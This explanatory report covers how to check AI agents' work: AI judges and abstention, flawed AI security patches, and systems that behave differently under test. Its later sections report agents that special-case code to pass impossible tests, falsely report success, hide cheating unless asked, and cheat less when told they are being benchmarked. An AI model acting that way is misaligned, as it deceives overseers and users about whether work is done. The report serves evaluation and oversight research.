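VeriCUA also separates "attested" evidence, such as the contents of a file, from "asserted" evidence, such as the agent's message that it saved the file. The judge can use an assertion to decide where to look, but not to mark a requirement as met. The surrounding software assigns these labels and rejects any finding that cites a check that never ran. In one test, an agent was supposed to record a single video but recorded three clips and reported success. Two other judges passed it, but VeriCUA looked in the phone's media store and found the extra clips.

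Sun, Yu and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a judge that saw only the final screenshot and with a checking script that an AI wrote for each task. All three used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash.

| Benchmark | False-pass rate, screenshot judge | False-pass rate, AI-written script | False-pass rate, VeriCUA | Share of cases VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
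| OSWorld (desktop software) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

The AndroidWorld figure rests on only three false passes. Still, VeriCUA had the lowest rate on all three benchmarks.

When VeriCUA could use only the screen on AndroidWorld, it reached a verdict in 45 percent of cases. Giving it access to files and databases as well raised this to 82 percent without adding any false passes.

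A company can give a judge this kind of access to its own systems, but an outside auditor usually can't read a shop's database. VeriCUA can also work from recordings alone, but its advantage is then less clear. On 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, it was right 87 percent of the time, while a single call to the stronger model Claude Opus 4.8 was right 90 percent of the time. On the hardest 284 of those runs, both were right about 70 percent of the time. These results suggest that new evidence helps a judge more than elaborate ways of rereading the same evidence.

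VeriCUA uses commands that can only read the device, and it checks that the data it examined hasn't changed. A judge working on a live service needs a similar restriction.

### What abstention buys and costs

Sun, Yu and colleagues publish enough percentages to reconstruct VeriCUA's verdicts on the 361 OSWorld runs to within one or two cases. In the table, the benchmark's own verdicts count as correct.

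| | Pass | Fail | Abstain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent failed the task | 28 | 136 | 37 | 201 |
| Agent completed the task | 114 | 4 | 42 | 160 |
| Total | 142 | 140 | 79 | 361 |

The 79 runs on which VeriCUA abstained were split almost evenly between failures and successes, so they were hard cases. If it had passed them all, its false-pass rate would have risen from 14 to 32 percent. If it had failed them all, it would have rejected 46 of the 160 successful runs. Abstaining avoids both kinds of error, but people then have to judge 22 percent of the cases.

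Sun, Yu and colleagues count abstentions as fails. This is sensible for choosing training examples, because losing a good one does little harm, but a regulator who did the same would accuse many companies that had done nothing wrong.

Abstention also doesn't help with the 28 failed runs that VeriCUA passed. Its fail verdicts were right about 97 percent of the time, but its pass verdicts only 80 percent. This may be partly because VeriCUA marks a requirement as met after one solid confirmation, but as unmet only after two separate refutations. A compliance checker could require two confirmations instead, but it would then abstain more often.

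Long lists of requirements make abstention more likely, because one unresolved item blocks a pass. VeriCUA recognised fewer successful runs as the number of essential requirements grew. A regulation with 20 conditions could therefore produce many abstentions, even if the judge is good at checking each condition separately.

Another attempt can settle some of these cases, especially if it uses different evidence. On one set of AndroidWorld runs, combining three attempts that used stored data and the screen's structure decided 78 percent of cases. Adding a fourth that used images raised this to 87 percent, and the decided verdicts were still about 96 percent accurate. Each attempt took about 100 seconds.

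### Believing the agent

An agent's closing message is the easiest evidence to read and often the least reliable. By the Universal Verifier's classification, Microsoft's small agent Fara-7B made about 0.9 false or unsupported claims per run on one web benchmark, and GPT-5 made about 0.4. VeriCUA failed to reject about one in five false reports of completion, fewer than the other two judges did.

Stronger models still have this problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent leading models to invent a new training technique. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the gain from a technique that people had designed.

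An agent can also report a fault in its own test as a fact about the system it is testing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A compliance agent could make the same mistake by reporting that a website ignores opt-out requests when the agent's own browser had timed out. The judge needs the technical log as well as the agent's report to catch this kind of error.

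### Misreading the screen

A judge can also have the right screenshot and misread it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try.

Kelly and colleagues then measured consistency. They had grouped the questions into families of four close variants, and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four tries each. The same five models averaged 86 percent. A checker that runs every night on pages with slightly different layouts needs similar consistency, since a single misreading can change its verdict.

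Across all 18 models, about 73 percent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent). A judge needs these skills to see which box has a tick or which of two buttons an arrow points to. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical questions but only 3 on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

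Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these numbers aren't error rates for ordinary screenshots. People also made mistakes, answering the original question in each family correctly 91 percent of the time.

About half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes. Repeating a judgment can expose the unstable answers, so that the checker can abstain, but not the errors that the model makes every time. To avoid those, it's better not to rely on the image where possible, for example by checking the page's code to see whether a box is ticked. On recorded web tasks, giving VeriCUA a structured description of each page along with the screenshots raised the share of cases it decided from 33 to 75 percent, with no loss of accuracy.

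Kelly and colleagues also used an AI judge to mark the answers against a reference answer. Another model reviewed the answers marked wrong and found that only about 3 percent might have been right. This is good evidence that the judge gave few false fails. But the second model didn't review the answers marked right, so it couldn't find false passes.

### Preferring its own work

Judges also tend to favour text they wrote themselves. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* describes an early way to measure this. A judge scores its own summary and another model's summary from one to five, and the measure is the other model's share of the combined score. If the judge gives its own summary a 3 and the other a 2, that share is 2/(2+3), or 0.4. A share below 0.5 means the judge preferred its own summary.

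A low share isn't necessarily bias, because the judge's own summary may be better. To find out, someone has to assess the quality independently. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests at the research group Epoch AI in which models preferred their own output to better human work. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work, and could be more so.

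A company runs into this problem if it has a model draft a privacy notice and then asks the same model whether the notice is clear. The bias probably matters less when the question has a definite answer, such as whether a file contains the required text. VeriCUA used Gemini 3 Flash as both agent and judge in its tests on live devices, but its rules of evidence probably limited the bias. A different model or a person should judge questions of quality or adequacy.

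### When people disagree about the right verdict

A judge's error rate always depends on somebody's view of the correct verdict. The Browserbase annotators had practised on 10 runs with model answers, but pairs of them still disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded on about a fifth of runs, and they disagreed more often about whether it had worked well.

Some of this disagreement comes from ambiguity in the task. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where the AI conference NeurIPS 2025 is being held. The conference had a secondary venue in Mexico City, and whether an answer can leave it out depends on why the user asked.

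Different groups of annotators also apply different standards. Rosset and colleagues had their own expert review 30 runs that annotators for another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, had labelled as successes. The expert rejected 8 of them, a false-pass share of 27 percent, which Rosset and colleagues call a false-positive rate. In one rejected run, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot.

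The automatic checkers behind benchmarks make mistakes too. VeriCUA passed 28 OSWorld runs that the official checker had marked as failures, but about 18 of those runs had actually succeeded. If the official checker's other labels are right, VeriCUA wrongly passed about 5.5 percent of failed runs, not 14 percent. But checking only the disagreements can't reveal failed runs that both passed.

For compliance checks, the reference labels have to come from people who know the law. The Universal Verifier's guidelines assume that a user won't mind if the agent rounds $5.95 to $6 or books a table through a different website from the one requested. A regulator enforcing a deadline of 15 business days may well object to 16. A judge that agrees with ordinary users may therefore be too lenient for an auditor, who can't tell this from its published error rates.

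When lawyers disagree about a case, a majority vote makes the label look more certain than it is. A better test would measure the AI judge's errors on undisputed cases and separately check whether it abstains on disputed ones. VeriCUA abstains when it lacks evidence or its attempts conflict, but more evidence won't settle what counts as an "adequate" disclosure. Someone with the authority to interpret the rule has to decide that and write the decision into the criteria before the next check.

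## Confirming that a fault has been repaired

After someone repairs a system that failed a check, a second check has to establish whether the repair worked. The best measurements of how often that second check is wrong come from software security, where researchers can run the same attack before and after a repair and compare an AI's repair with one by the software's developers.

The attack is usually a proof-of-concept exploit, an input or program that triggers a security fault and so shows that it exists. The repair is a patch, a change to the software meant to remove the fault. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, found that most leading AI repair systems check a patch in three steps:

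1. Build the program with the patch and confirm that it compiles.
2. Run the project's existing tests.
3. Run the exploit again and confirm that it no longer works.

Passing all three steps does not prove that a patch is correct. Compiling shows only that the patch is valid code. The existing tests did not reveal the fault, so they may not cover the code around it either. The exploit is only one of many inputs that might trigger the fault. A patch that deleted the faulty feature would pass all three steps if no existing test used that feature.

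### A patch that stops the crash but gives the wrong result

Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fault in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. PHP's range() function takes two ends and returns the values between them. PHP's manual says if one end is a number and the other is text, the function should return numbers. The call range(9.9, '0') should therefore count down from 9.9 to 0.9, but it crashed.

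The fault came from a shortcut in how the function checked for text. PHP gives each type of value a code number, usually 6 for text, and the function treated both ends as text if their codes added up to 12 or more. In this call the codes were 5 and 7, which also add up to 12, so PHP tried to read the number 9.9 as text.

The developers replaced the sum with a separate test of each code, so a mixed pair goes to the part of the function that handles numbers. An AI repair system kept the sum and added a check just before the point of the crash. Its version stops with an error message if either end is not text.

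| | Original code | AI system's patch | Developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of range(9.9, '0') | Crash | Error message | Ten numbers, from 9.9 to 0.9 |
| Does the exploit still cause a crash? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the patch pass the existing tests? | – | Yes | Yes |
| Does the function give the right answer? | No | No | Yes |

An error message is better than a crash, and it would meet an instruction that said only to stop the crash. But PHP still rejects a call that its manual allows, and the three-step check can't distinguish between the two patches.

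### How often a passed patch is wrong

The PHP developers also added a test for the right answer, as many projects do when they fix a fault. Yu and colleagues collected 209 past faults with such tests from 20 open-source C and C++ projects, and named the collection PVBench. Three AI repair systems, each running on GPT-4.1 and on Claude Sonnet 4, then tried to repair every fault five times.

Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 passed the usual check. Yu and colleagues then ran the developers' new tests on those 2,952, and 1,250 (42 percent) failed. The failure rate ranged from 32 to 50 percent across the six combinations of system and model.

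The 42 percent is a false-pass share, the proportion of passing patches that were wrong. If every unsuccessful attempt counts as a bad patch, the usual check passed 1,250 of 4,568 bad patches, a false-pass rate of 27 percent. The false-pass share is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to install a patch that has already passed.

Yu and colleagues compared the failed patches with the developers' own. About 54 percent changed the right part of the program but broke its documented behaviour, as in the range() example. Another 41 percent changed a different function from the one the developers repaired, often where the program crashed rather than where the fault began.

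The remaining 4 percent had other coding problems. One patch for the compiler project LLVM tried to detect when a number had grown too large by checking whether it had wrapped around to a smaller value. C++ lets compilers assume that this kind of overflow never happens, so the compiler may delete the check from the running program even though a reviewer can still see it in the source code.

Some bad patches pass even the developers' tests. Yu and colleagues reviewed the 1,702 patches that passed and found that about three-quarters did the same thing as the developers' patch. But 172, or 10 percent, avoided the problem without solving it, for example by reserving far more memory than the program needed or by deleting the line that detected the error. Such a patch is wrong whether or not the model wrote it deliberately to satisfy a test. Counting these patches as false passes raises the usual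 check's false-pass share from 42 to 48 percent.

However, some of the 1,250 failures may be sound patches. Many of the new tests compare the program's output with an expected text, including the wording of error messages, so a patch that handles a bad input safely but words its message differently would fail. Yu and colleagues sorted the failures by what was wrong with the patch, and had no category for sound patches that failed.

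Some faults were much harder to repair than others. For 31 percent of them, every patch that passed the usual check also passed the new tests. For 28 percent, every such patch failed the new tests, so asking the same systems for another patch would probably have produced another false pass.

### Newer agents, reviewed by hand

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out in the first half of 2025. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a test of newer models on 63 crashes from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this competition for systems that find and repair faults without human help, and Team Atlanta won it in 2025.

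The team combined four coding agents with five models to make ten set-ups. Each set-up had up to three attempts at every crash and was given the error messages from its failed attempts. The team used the three-step check to determine when to stop. They then reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand, with a second review for 456 of them.

About 20 percent of the passing patches from the best set-ups were wrong, compared with about 40 percent for the weakest. The best set-ups correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 faults, and the weakest about 36. Those rounded figures imply that the weakest set-up passed the check about 60 times and the best about 56, so a buyer who ranked them by number of passes might have chosen the weakest.

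*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition, reports an earlier test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, on the same faults. Running in Claude Code, the model repaired 33 of the 63 faults correctly, and 38 percent of its passing patches were wrong. For a simple agent built specifically to write patches, 46 percent were wrong. The lowest share of passing patches that are wrong has therefore roughly halved in about a year, but one in five is still too many to install them without review.

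Team Atlanta found 145 wrong patches among those that passed, and put some of them in more than one group:

| What was wrong | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | Added a needed check, but also an early exit that skipped later work |
| Treated the symptom | 38 | Enlarged a block of memory instead of correcting the calculation that overran it |
| Gave incomplete protection | 28 | Limited the size of memory requests, but set the limit too high |
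| Misused a function or type | 15 | Relied on the length that a network packet gives for itself, which an attacker controls |
| Chose the wrong defence | 15 | Allowed some types of remote lookup when the right fix was to turn lookups off |
| Divided the reviewers | 4 | A reasonable but imperfect patch |

Errors in the first group mostly harm legitimate users, who may notice that something has stopped working. Errors in the next four groups can leave a way in for an attacker, which may go unnoticed until someone uses it.

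Team Atlanta also tested whether an agent running GPT-5.3 Codex could choose the best of several patches that different agents had written for the same fault. All the patches had passed the usual check, and the agent was told only that some might still be wrong. On faults with at least one wrong patch, its choices did better than every individual agent's patches in most of the comparisons and tied with the best agent's in the rest. Choosing from three patches worked best on average, and adding more didn't reliably help.

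Comparing candidate patches probably helps because a patch that only hides a crash looks worse beside one that removes the cause. It can't help when every candidate is wrong, which may often happen with faults like the 28 percent in PVBench that produced only false passes.

Each set-up ran only once, so a difference of two or three patches between them could be luck, but the gap between 20 and 40 percent is much larger.

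### The 1Password study

Results were worse on a small set of difficult faults. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (August 2026, updated October) covers six recently disclosed faults in software such as Linux and Chrome. Repairing each one completely required changes in several places. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 6,480 patches, and 1Password excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official repair.

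Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0 percent fixed the fault without harmful side effects. Another 20.1 percent fixed it but wrongly changed how the software behaved, for example by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones. The other 53.9 percent left the fault in place, added a new one, or both. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, 49.3 percent of all patches, including most of this last group, left at least one route open for an attack.

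The 26.0 percent is a share of all the patches, including those that an automatic check would have rejected, so it does not mean that 74 percent of the patches that pass such a check are wrong. The most comparable figure from PVBench is 27 percent, the share of attempts that passed every test (1,702 of 6,270). Team Atlanta's agents correctly repaired between 57 and 71 percent of the faults, but they had up to three attempts at each.

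Critics objected that 1Password's constraints may have held the agents back, a possibility acknowledged in the updated post. The study used default settings and cost limits, and some of the instructions deliberately gave the wrong cause or the wrong repair. Only 15 percent of the patches made with those instructions fixed the fault cleanly. But even with carefully checked guidance the figure was 31 percent, so the misleading instructions explain only a small part of the poor result. CyberScoop points out that the study also left out newer models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

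The grading is a bigger problem. Citing the August version of the paper, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, reports that the two models under test also graded the patches, and that their grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9 percent of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that these agents often failed on hard repairs, but its exact percentages are doubtful.

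1Password also found that more than a third of the patches that did fix the fault were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, attackers could run their own commands by sending text to an unsafe component. The models often "escaped" certain characters, which means marking them so that the software treats them as ordinary text and not as part of a command. That may stop the known attack, but a differently worded one might still reach the unsafe component. A proper repair replaces the component with a restricted one.

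### Trying variants of the attack

The obvious way to catch a fragile patch is to test it against more than one exploit. In the AI Cyber Challenge final, the organisers tested each patch against the exploits that all seven teams had found for the same fault. A patch that stopped its own team's exploit could still fail if another team's exploit worked against it, according to lkmidas, a member of one finalist team (*Two-year Recap*).

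Under this test, Zhang and colleagues report that patch accuracy was 100 percent for Shellphish, 84 percent for Team Atlanta and 79 percent for Trail of Bits, but only 32 percent for Theori and 23 percent for Fuzzing Brain. Before submitting a patch, the more accurate systems tended to try several exploits, ask a model to criticise the patch, or attack the patched program with new inputs.

This last method is called fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes. But Fuzzing Brain also fuzzed after patching, and it had the lowest accuracy of the five. Its bad submissions were concentrated in one or two challenges, so the cause may have been poor handling of duplicates more than poor testing. Shellphish's perfect score was also partly due to strict filtering and to which faults it happened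 to patch.

A fuzzer that checks only for crashes will miss faults that give wrong results without a crash. When Zhang and colleagues tried Claude Code and the simple patch-writing agent on the competition's faults, one patch for an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

### Comparing the old version with the new one

Running the old and new versions side by side can reveal this kind of damage. Wang and Meng, in *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing*, built a tool called SlicePatch that does this for websites written in PHP, which often have no usable tests. It works as follows:

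1. Run the original exploit against the patched website.
2. If the exploit fails, set up one copy of the website with the old code and another with the new code.
3. Send both copies the same requests, including variants of the attack, for an hour.
4. Reject the patch if any attack still works, if the new code produces errors that the old code didn't, or if the two copies answer a harmless request differently. Differences such as the time of day don't count.
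5. Return the evidence to the model so that it can try again.

Wang and Meng tried this with seven models on 96 known faults. The models produced about 7,000 defective patches. Rerunning the exploit caught 64.3 percent of these, and the comparison caught the other 35.7 percent. If the comparison missed very few defective patches, 35.7 percent is roughly the false-pass rate of rerunning the exploit alone. Wang and Meng also describe it as the share of "seemingly correct patches" that are wrong, but that would be the false-pass share, which is a percentage of the patches that passed, not of the defective patches.

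The rate also depends on which model writes the patches. 20 percent of GPT-5's defective patches got past the original exploit, compared with 44 percent of DeepSeek V3's.

The comparison had its own problems. In one case, a patch broke the code that handled logins on a photo-gallery website. The testing program spent the whole hour trying to log in and never reached the code it was supposed to attack. It therefore found no successful attacks, and SlicePatch passed the patch. Wang and Meng corrected this by treating repeated login failures as a failed test. A checker should confirm that its attack reached the repaired code before it counts the attack's failure as evidence that the repair worked.

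The comparison also rejected two valid repairs. In both cases the requests could change permissions or database settings, and a change sometimes succeeded on one copy of the website but not on the other. The copies then gave different answers for reasons unrelated to the patch. Resetting both databases between requests would probably have prevented this, but Wang and Meng decided it would slow testing too much.

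Comparing versions also wouldn't have caught the bad range() patch. That patch changes the result only for calls that used to crash, so the old version has no correct answer to compare with. Catching it requires knowing what the function should return.

### Testing for the right answer

The developers' new tests in PVBench contain this knowledge. Some compare the program's final output with the expected output, and others check the result of each step. For example, one Python command crashed when a user gave it an empty value instead of a file name. The developers' test requires Python to report a specific type of error for that input and for another invalid input.

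Developers usually write such a test after working out the correct repair, so it isn't available to an AI system repairing a newly discovered fault. Yu and colleagues accept that their method is therefore better for evaluating repair systems than for use inside one.

A company could ask someone to write a test of the expected behaviour, based on the manual, before seeing the patch. An AI model could draft this test, preferably a different model from the one writing the patch. If the same model writes both on the mistaken assumption that range() should refuse mixed inputs, the patch will be wrong but will still pass the test.

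A test can also be too narrow. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (giovannigatti, 2026) found that five security tests rejected valid repairs that differed from the expected ones. Correcting the tests raised each model's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points without changing the models' ranking. A developer relying on the original tests would have thrown away good patches.

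It helps to test only the required behaviour. If a program must refuse an oversized file, the test should check that it refuses the file and keeps running, but should not require a particular message. When a patch passes the attack tests but fails a test of behaviour, a person should examine both the patch and the test before deciding which is wrong.

### Testing again after release

The official repair can be wrong too. flyingpenguin describes one such case, "Copy Fail", a fault in Linux that let ordinary users gain full control of a machine. The maintainers' first repair contained a small counting error, which they corrected in the next change to the code. 1Password's graders used the uncorrected repair as their model answer. Of 783 AI-written patches for this fault, 248 contained the same counting error, and the graders noticed it in only 24.

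A company that closed its repair order when the first official patch arrived would have installed the counting error. Companies should instead keep the exploit and the behaviour tests and rerun them on each new release, which also guards against later changes that accidentally undo the repair.

The tests should run on the finished program that users will receive, because the compiler can remove a safeguard that is visible in the source code, as in the LLVM example.

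None of these tests proves that a fault is gone, and they all take time. 1Password reports that generating and checking a patch cost between $2 and $3 on average, but that figure excludes confirming that the patch blocks every route of attack and preserves normal behaviour. In feedback on the study, Anthropic said that verification should rely on running the software instead of only inspecting the code, and that human experts should still do the final review.

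### Faults are piling up

AI now finds faults much faster than people can verify and repair them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme to find faults in important software before attackers do. By 22 May, the model Claude Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible faults in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had carefully assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587, or about 91 percent, were real. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical faults to software maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Patching such a fault took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report faults more slowly.

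The number of patches in May was low partly because maintainers normally have 90 days before a fault becomes public, but later figures show that timing was not the only reason. The table covers disclosed faults of every severity. The May figures come from a copy of Anthropic's dashboard in a mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

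| Date | Faults disclosed | Known to be patched | Share patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The number of unpatched faults almost tripled, even though the share patched doubled. Even if all 629 patches were for faults disclosed by May, 967 of those faults would have had no known patch more than five months later.

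Some of these may not be open faults. Maintainers sometimes repair a fault without announcing it, and Anthropic then relies on Claude to look for the repair. Other reports turn out to be mistaken or unnecessary. About five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck (2026) counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones.

The security writer Bruce Schneier said in May that something about the data seemed "fishy" because almost nothing had been patched, and he criticised Anthropic for withholding details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic withholds them because publishing an unpatched fault would help attackers. That is a good reason, but it makes the figures hard for outsiders to check.

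Anthropic has since said it will shift its support from finding faults towards disclosing and fixing them and getting patched software into use. AI-written patches could save maintainers a lot of work, but only if checking a patch takes less time than writing one. If one in five passing patches is wrong, maintainers can't accept passing patches without review.

### When the patch reaches users

A fault that Anthropic lists as "patched" may still be present on millions of machines. For example, Mythos Preview found a fault in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The fault would let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine to the user. The maintainers have repaired the library, but a device stays vulnerable until its manufacturer includes the new version in an update and someone installs that update.

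Companies can repair faults faster when they control the software. Anthropic says businesses used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 faults in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic doesn't give an error rate for those patches.

For a deployed system, the statement "the fault is repaired" combines several predicates:

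| Predicate | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| The patch removes the fault | Variants of the exploit, and expert review |
| The software still works as it should | Behaviour tests, and a comparison with the old version |
| The released version contains the patch | Tests on the finished program |
| Every affected machine has that version | A complete list of machines, with a version check on each |
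| Every affected machine is running that version | A check of the running program, and a safe form of the exploit where possible |

The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose a company installs a patched library on all 200 of its servers but doesn't restart three of them. A scan of the installed files will show all 200 as up to date, but programs on those three servers may still be running the old library from memory.

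## Systems that behave differently under test

Every test of a deployed system assumes that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. An auditor who tests an opt-out form in March wants to know what will happen to customers in April. If a system can distinguish a test from real use and acts differently in each, its behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes this point about AI models, and it also applies to cars and websites.

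A system can behave differently under test because its maker programmed it to recognise the test, because developers fitted it to the test without meaning to deceive anyone, or because it is an AI model that can tell it is being tested. In all these cases the measurements are real, not fabricated, but they can still lead to a false pass.

### The Volkswagen diesels

Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software on some diesel vehicles that detected an emissions test and turned on full emissions controls only during the test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. US law prohibits such software, known as a "defeat device".

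A laboratory test is easy to distinguish from ordinary driving because the car stands on rollers, follows a fixed pattern of speeds, and doesn't need steering. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen admitted its cars had a second set of engine settings intended to run only during certification tests. The laboratory measurements were therefore accurate for settings that customers never drove with.

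The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University research centre that did the tests. The researchers were not looking for a defeat device when they exposed the gap. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how the team fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on set routes in California. One car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. The team also tested two of the three on rollers at the Californian regulator's laboratory, to compare each car in both settings.

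One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions standard by a factor of 15 to 35 on the road, and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). These gaps were too large to dismiss as ordinary variation from hills, traffic and weather.

The measurements still didn't show the cause. The team tested the cars between March and May 2013 and reported the results a year later in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation.

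ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, totalling more than 140 hours of driving. At the time, a European Commission working group was already preparing to add on-road tests to type approval, the official approval a new model needs before sale. These tests have applied to new models since September 2017, so a car that turns off its emissions controls outside the laboratory should now fail.

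However, the rules first let a car emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later 1.43 times, partly to allow for errors in portable instruments. The test also covers only a set range of temperatures, altitudes and driving conditions, so a pass is weaker evidence of a car's emissions outside that range, such as on a cold morning on a mountain road.

Excess emissions extended beyond Volkswagen. Across 11 major vehicle markets, light diesel vehicles that had met the limits in the laboratory emitted an average of 2.3 times the limit in real use, according to ICCT (2017). For heavy diesel vehicles, the figure was 1.45 times. These averages can't separate the excess caused by defeat devices from the excess caused by engineers designing vehicles for the test.

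### Code that fits the test

AI coding agents make this second cause easier to study. A developer typically gives an agent a program description and some tests, and asks it to make the tests pass. Suppose a function counts business days, and one test wrongly expects 16 days between two dates that are 15 business days apart. The agent should report that the test is wrong. But it can add a line that returns 16 for those two dates, which programmers call special-casing. All the tests then pass, but the function gives a wrong answer for those dates.

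ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, deliberately alters the tests of existing programming tasks so that no correct solution can pass. Every pass therefore involves cheating. Ghosh (2026) recounts in *Truthgate* that leading models often passed anyway, in some cases by modifying the tests. Ghosh then tried three newer Claude models on two versions of the benchmark's shorter programming tasks, one in which a single test expected the wrong value and one in which the tests contradicted each other.

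| Model | Passed with one wrong test | Passed with contradictory tests | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (6%) | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3%) | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

The agents could edit the test files, but every pass came from special-casing, so a checker that only confirmed that the test files were unchanged would have found nothing wrong. Repeated failures also don't explain all of the cheating. Across the whole study, which included runs with a warning about monitoring, 16 of the 55 cheats were in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any test.

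These rates are for impossible tasks, and special-casing should be rarer when a correct solution exists. But ordinary tests contain mistakes too. In one of the study's supposedly unaltered tasks, a test contradicted the task description, and agents adjusted their code to pass the test.

When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 runs. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 runs. An auditor should therefore always ask, but can't count on a truthful answer. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which all five leading models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

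Cheating can greatly inflate a pass rate. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. Their average pass rate was 41.5 percent, but only 26.1 percent after excluding passes obtained by cheating, such as by finding a published solution. This means 37 percent of the passes were false. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3 percent of one set of logs and in 3.4 percent of another set's successful runs. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap, but a low reported rate may also mean that nobody looked closely. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although instructions made four of the models cheat more.

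It is hard to say whether any of this involves an intent to deceive. Developers often train agents by rewarding them for passing tests, which can teach special-casing without anyone intending it. Special-casing differs from the mistaken patches that pass a security check because its only purpose is to satisfy the test.

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). That would be good news for anyone who relies on agents to write software, if the models behave as well outside the tests.

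### AI models that recognise a test

A small experiment in November 2026 gives a reason to doubt good test results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in environments that tempt a model to cheat. It cheated about 10 percent of the time on average, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57 to 53 percent.

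Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its low score may partly reflect how easy the traps were to recognise. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The striking result comes from a single environment.

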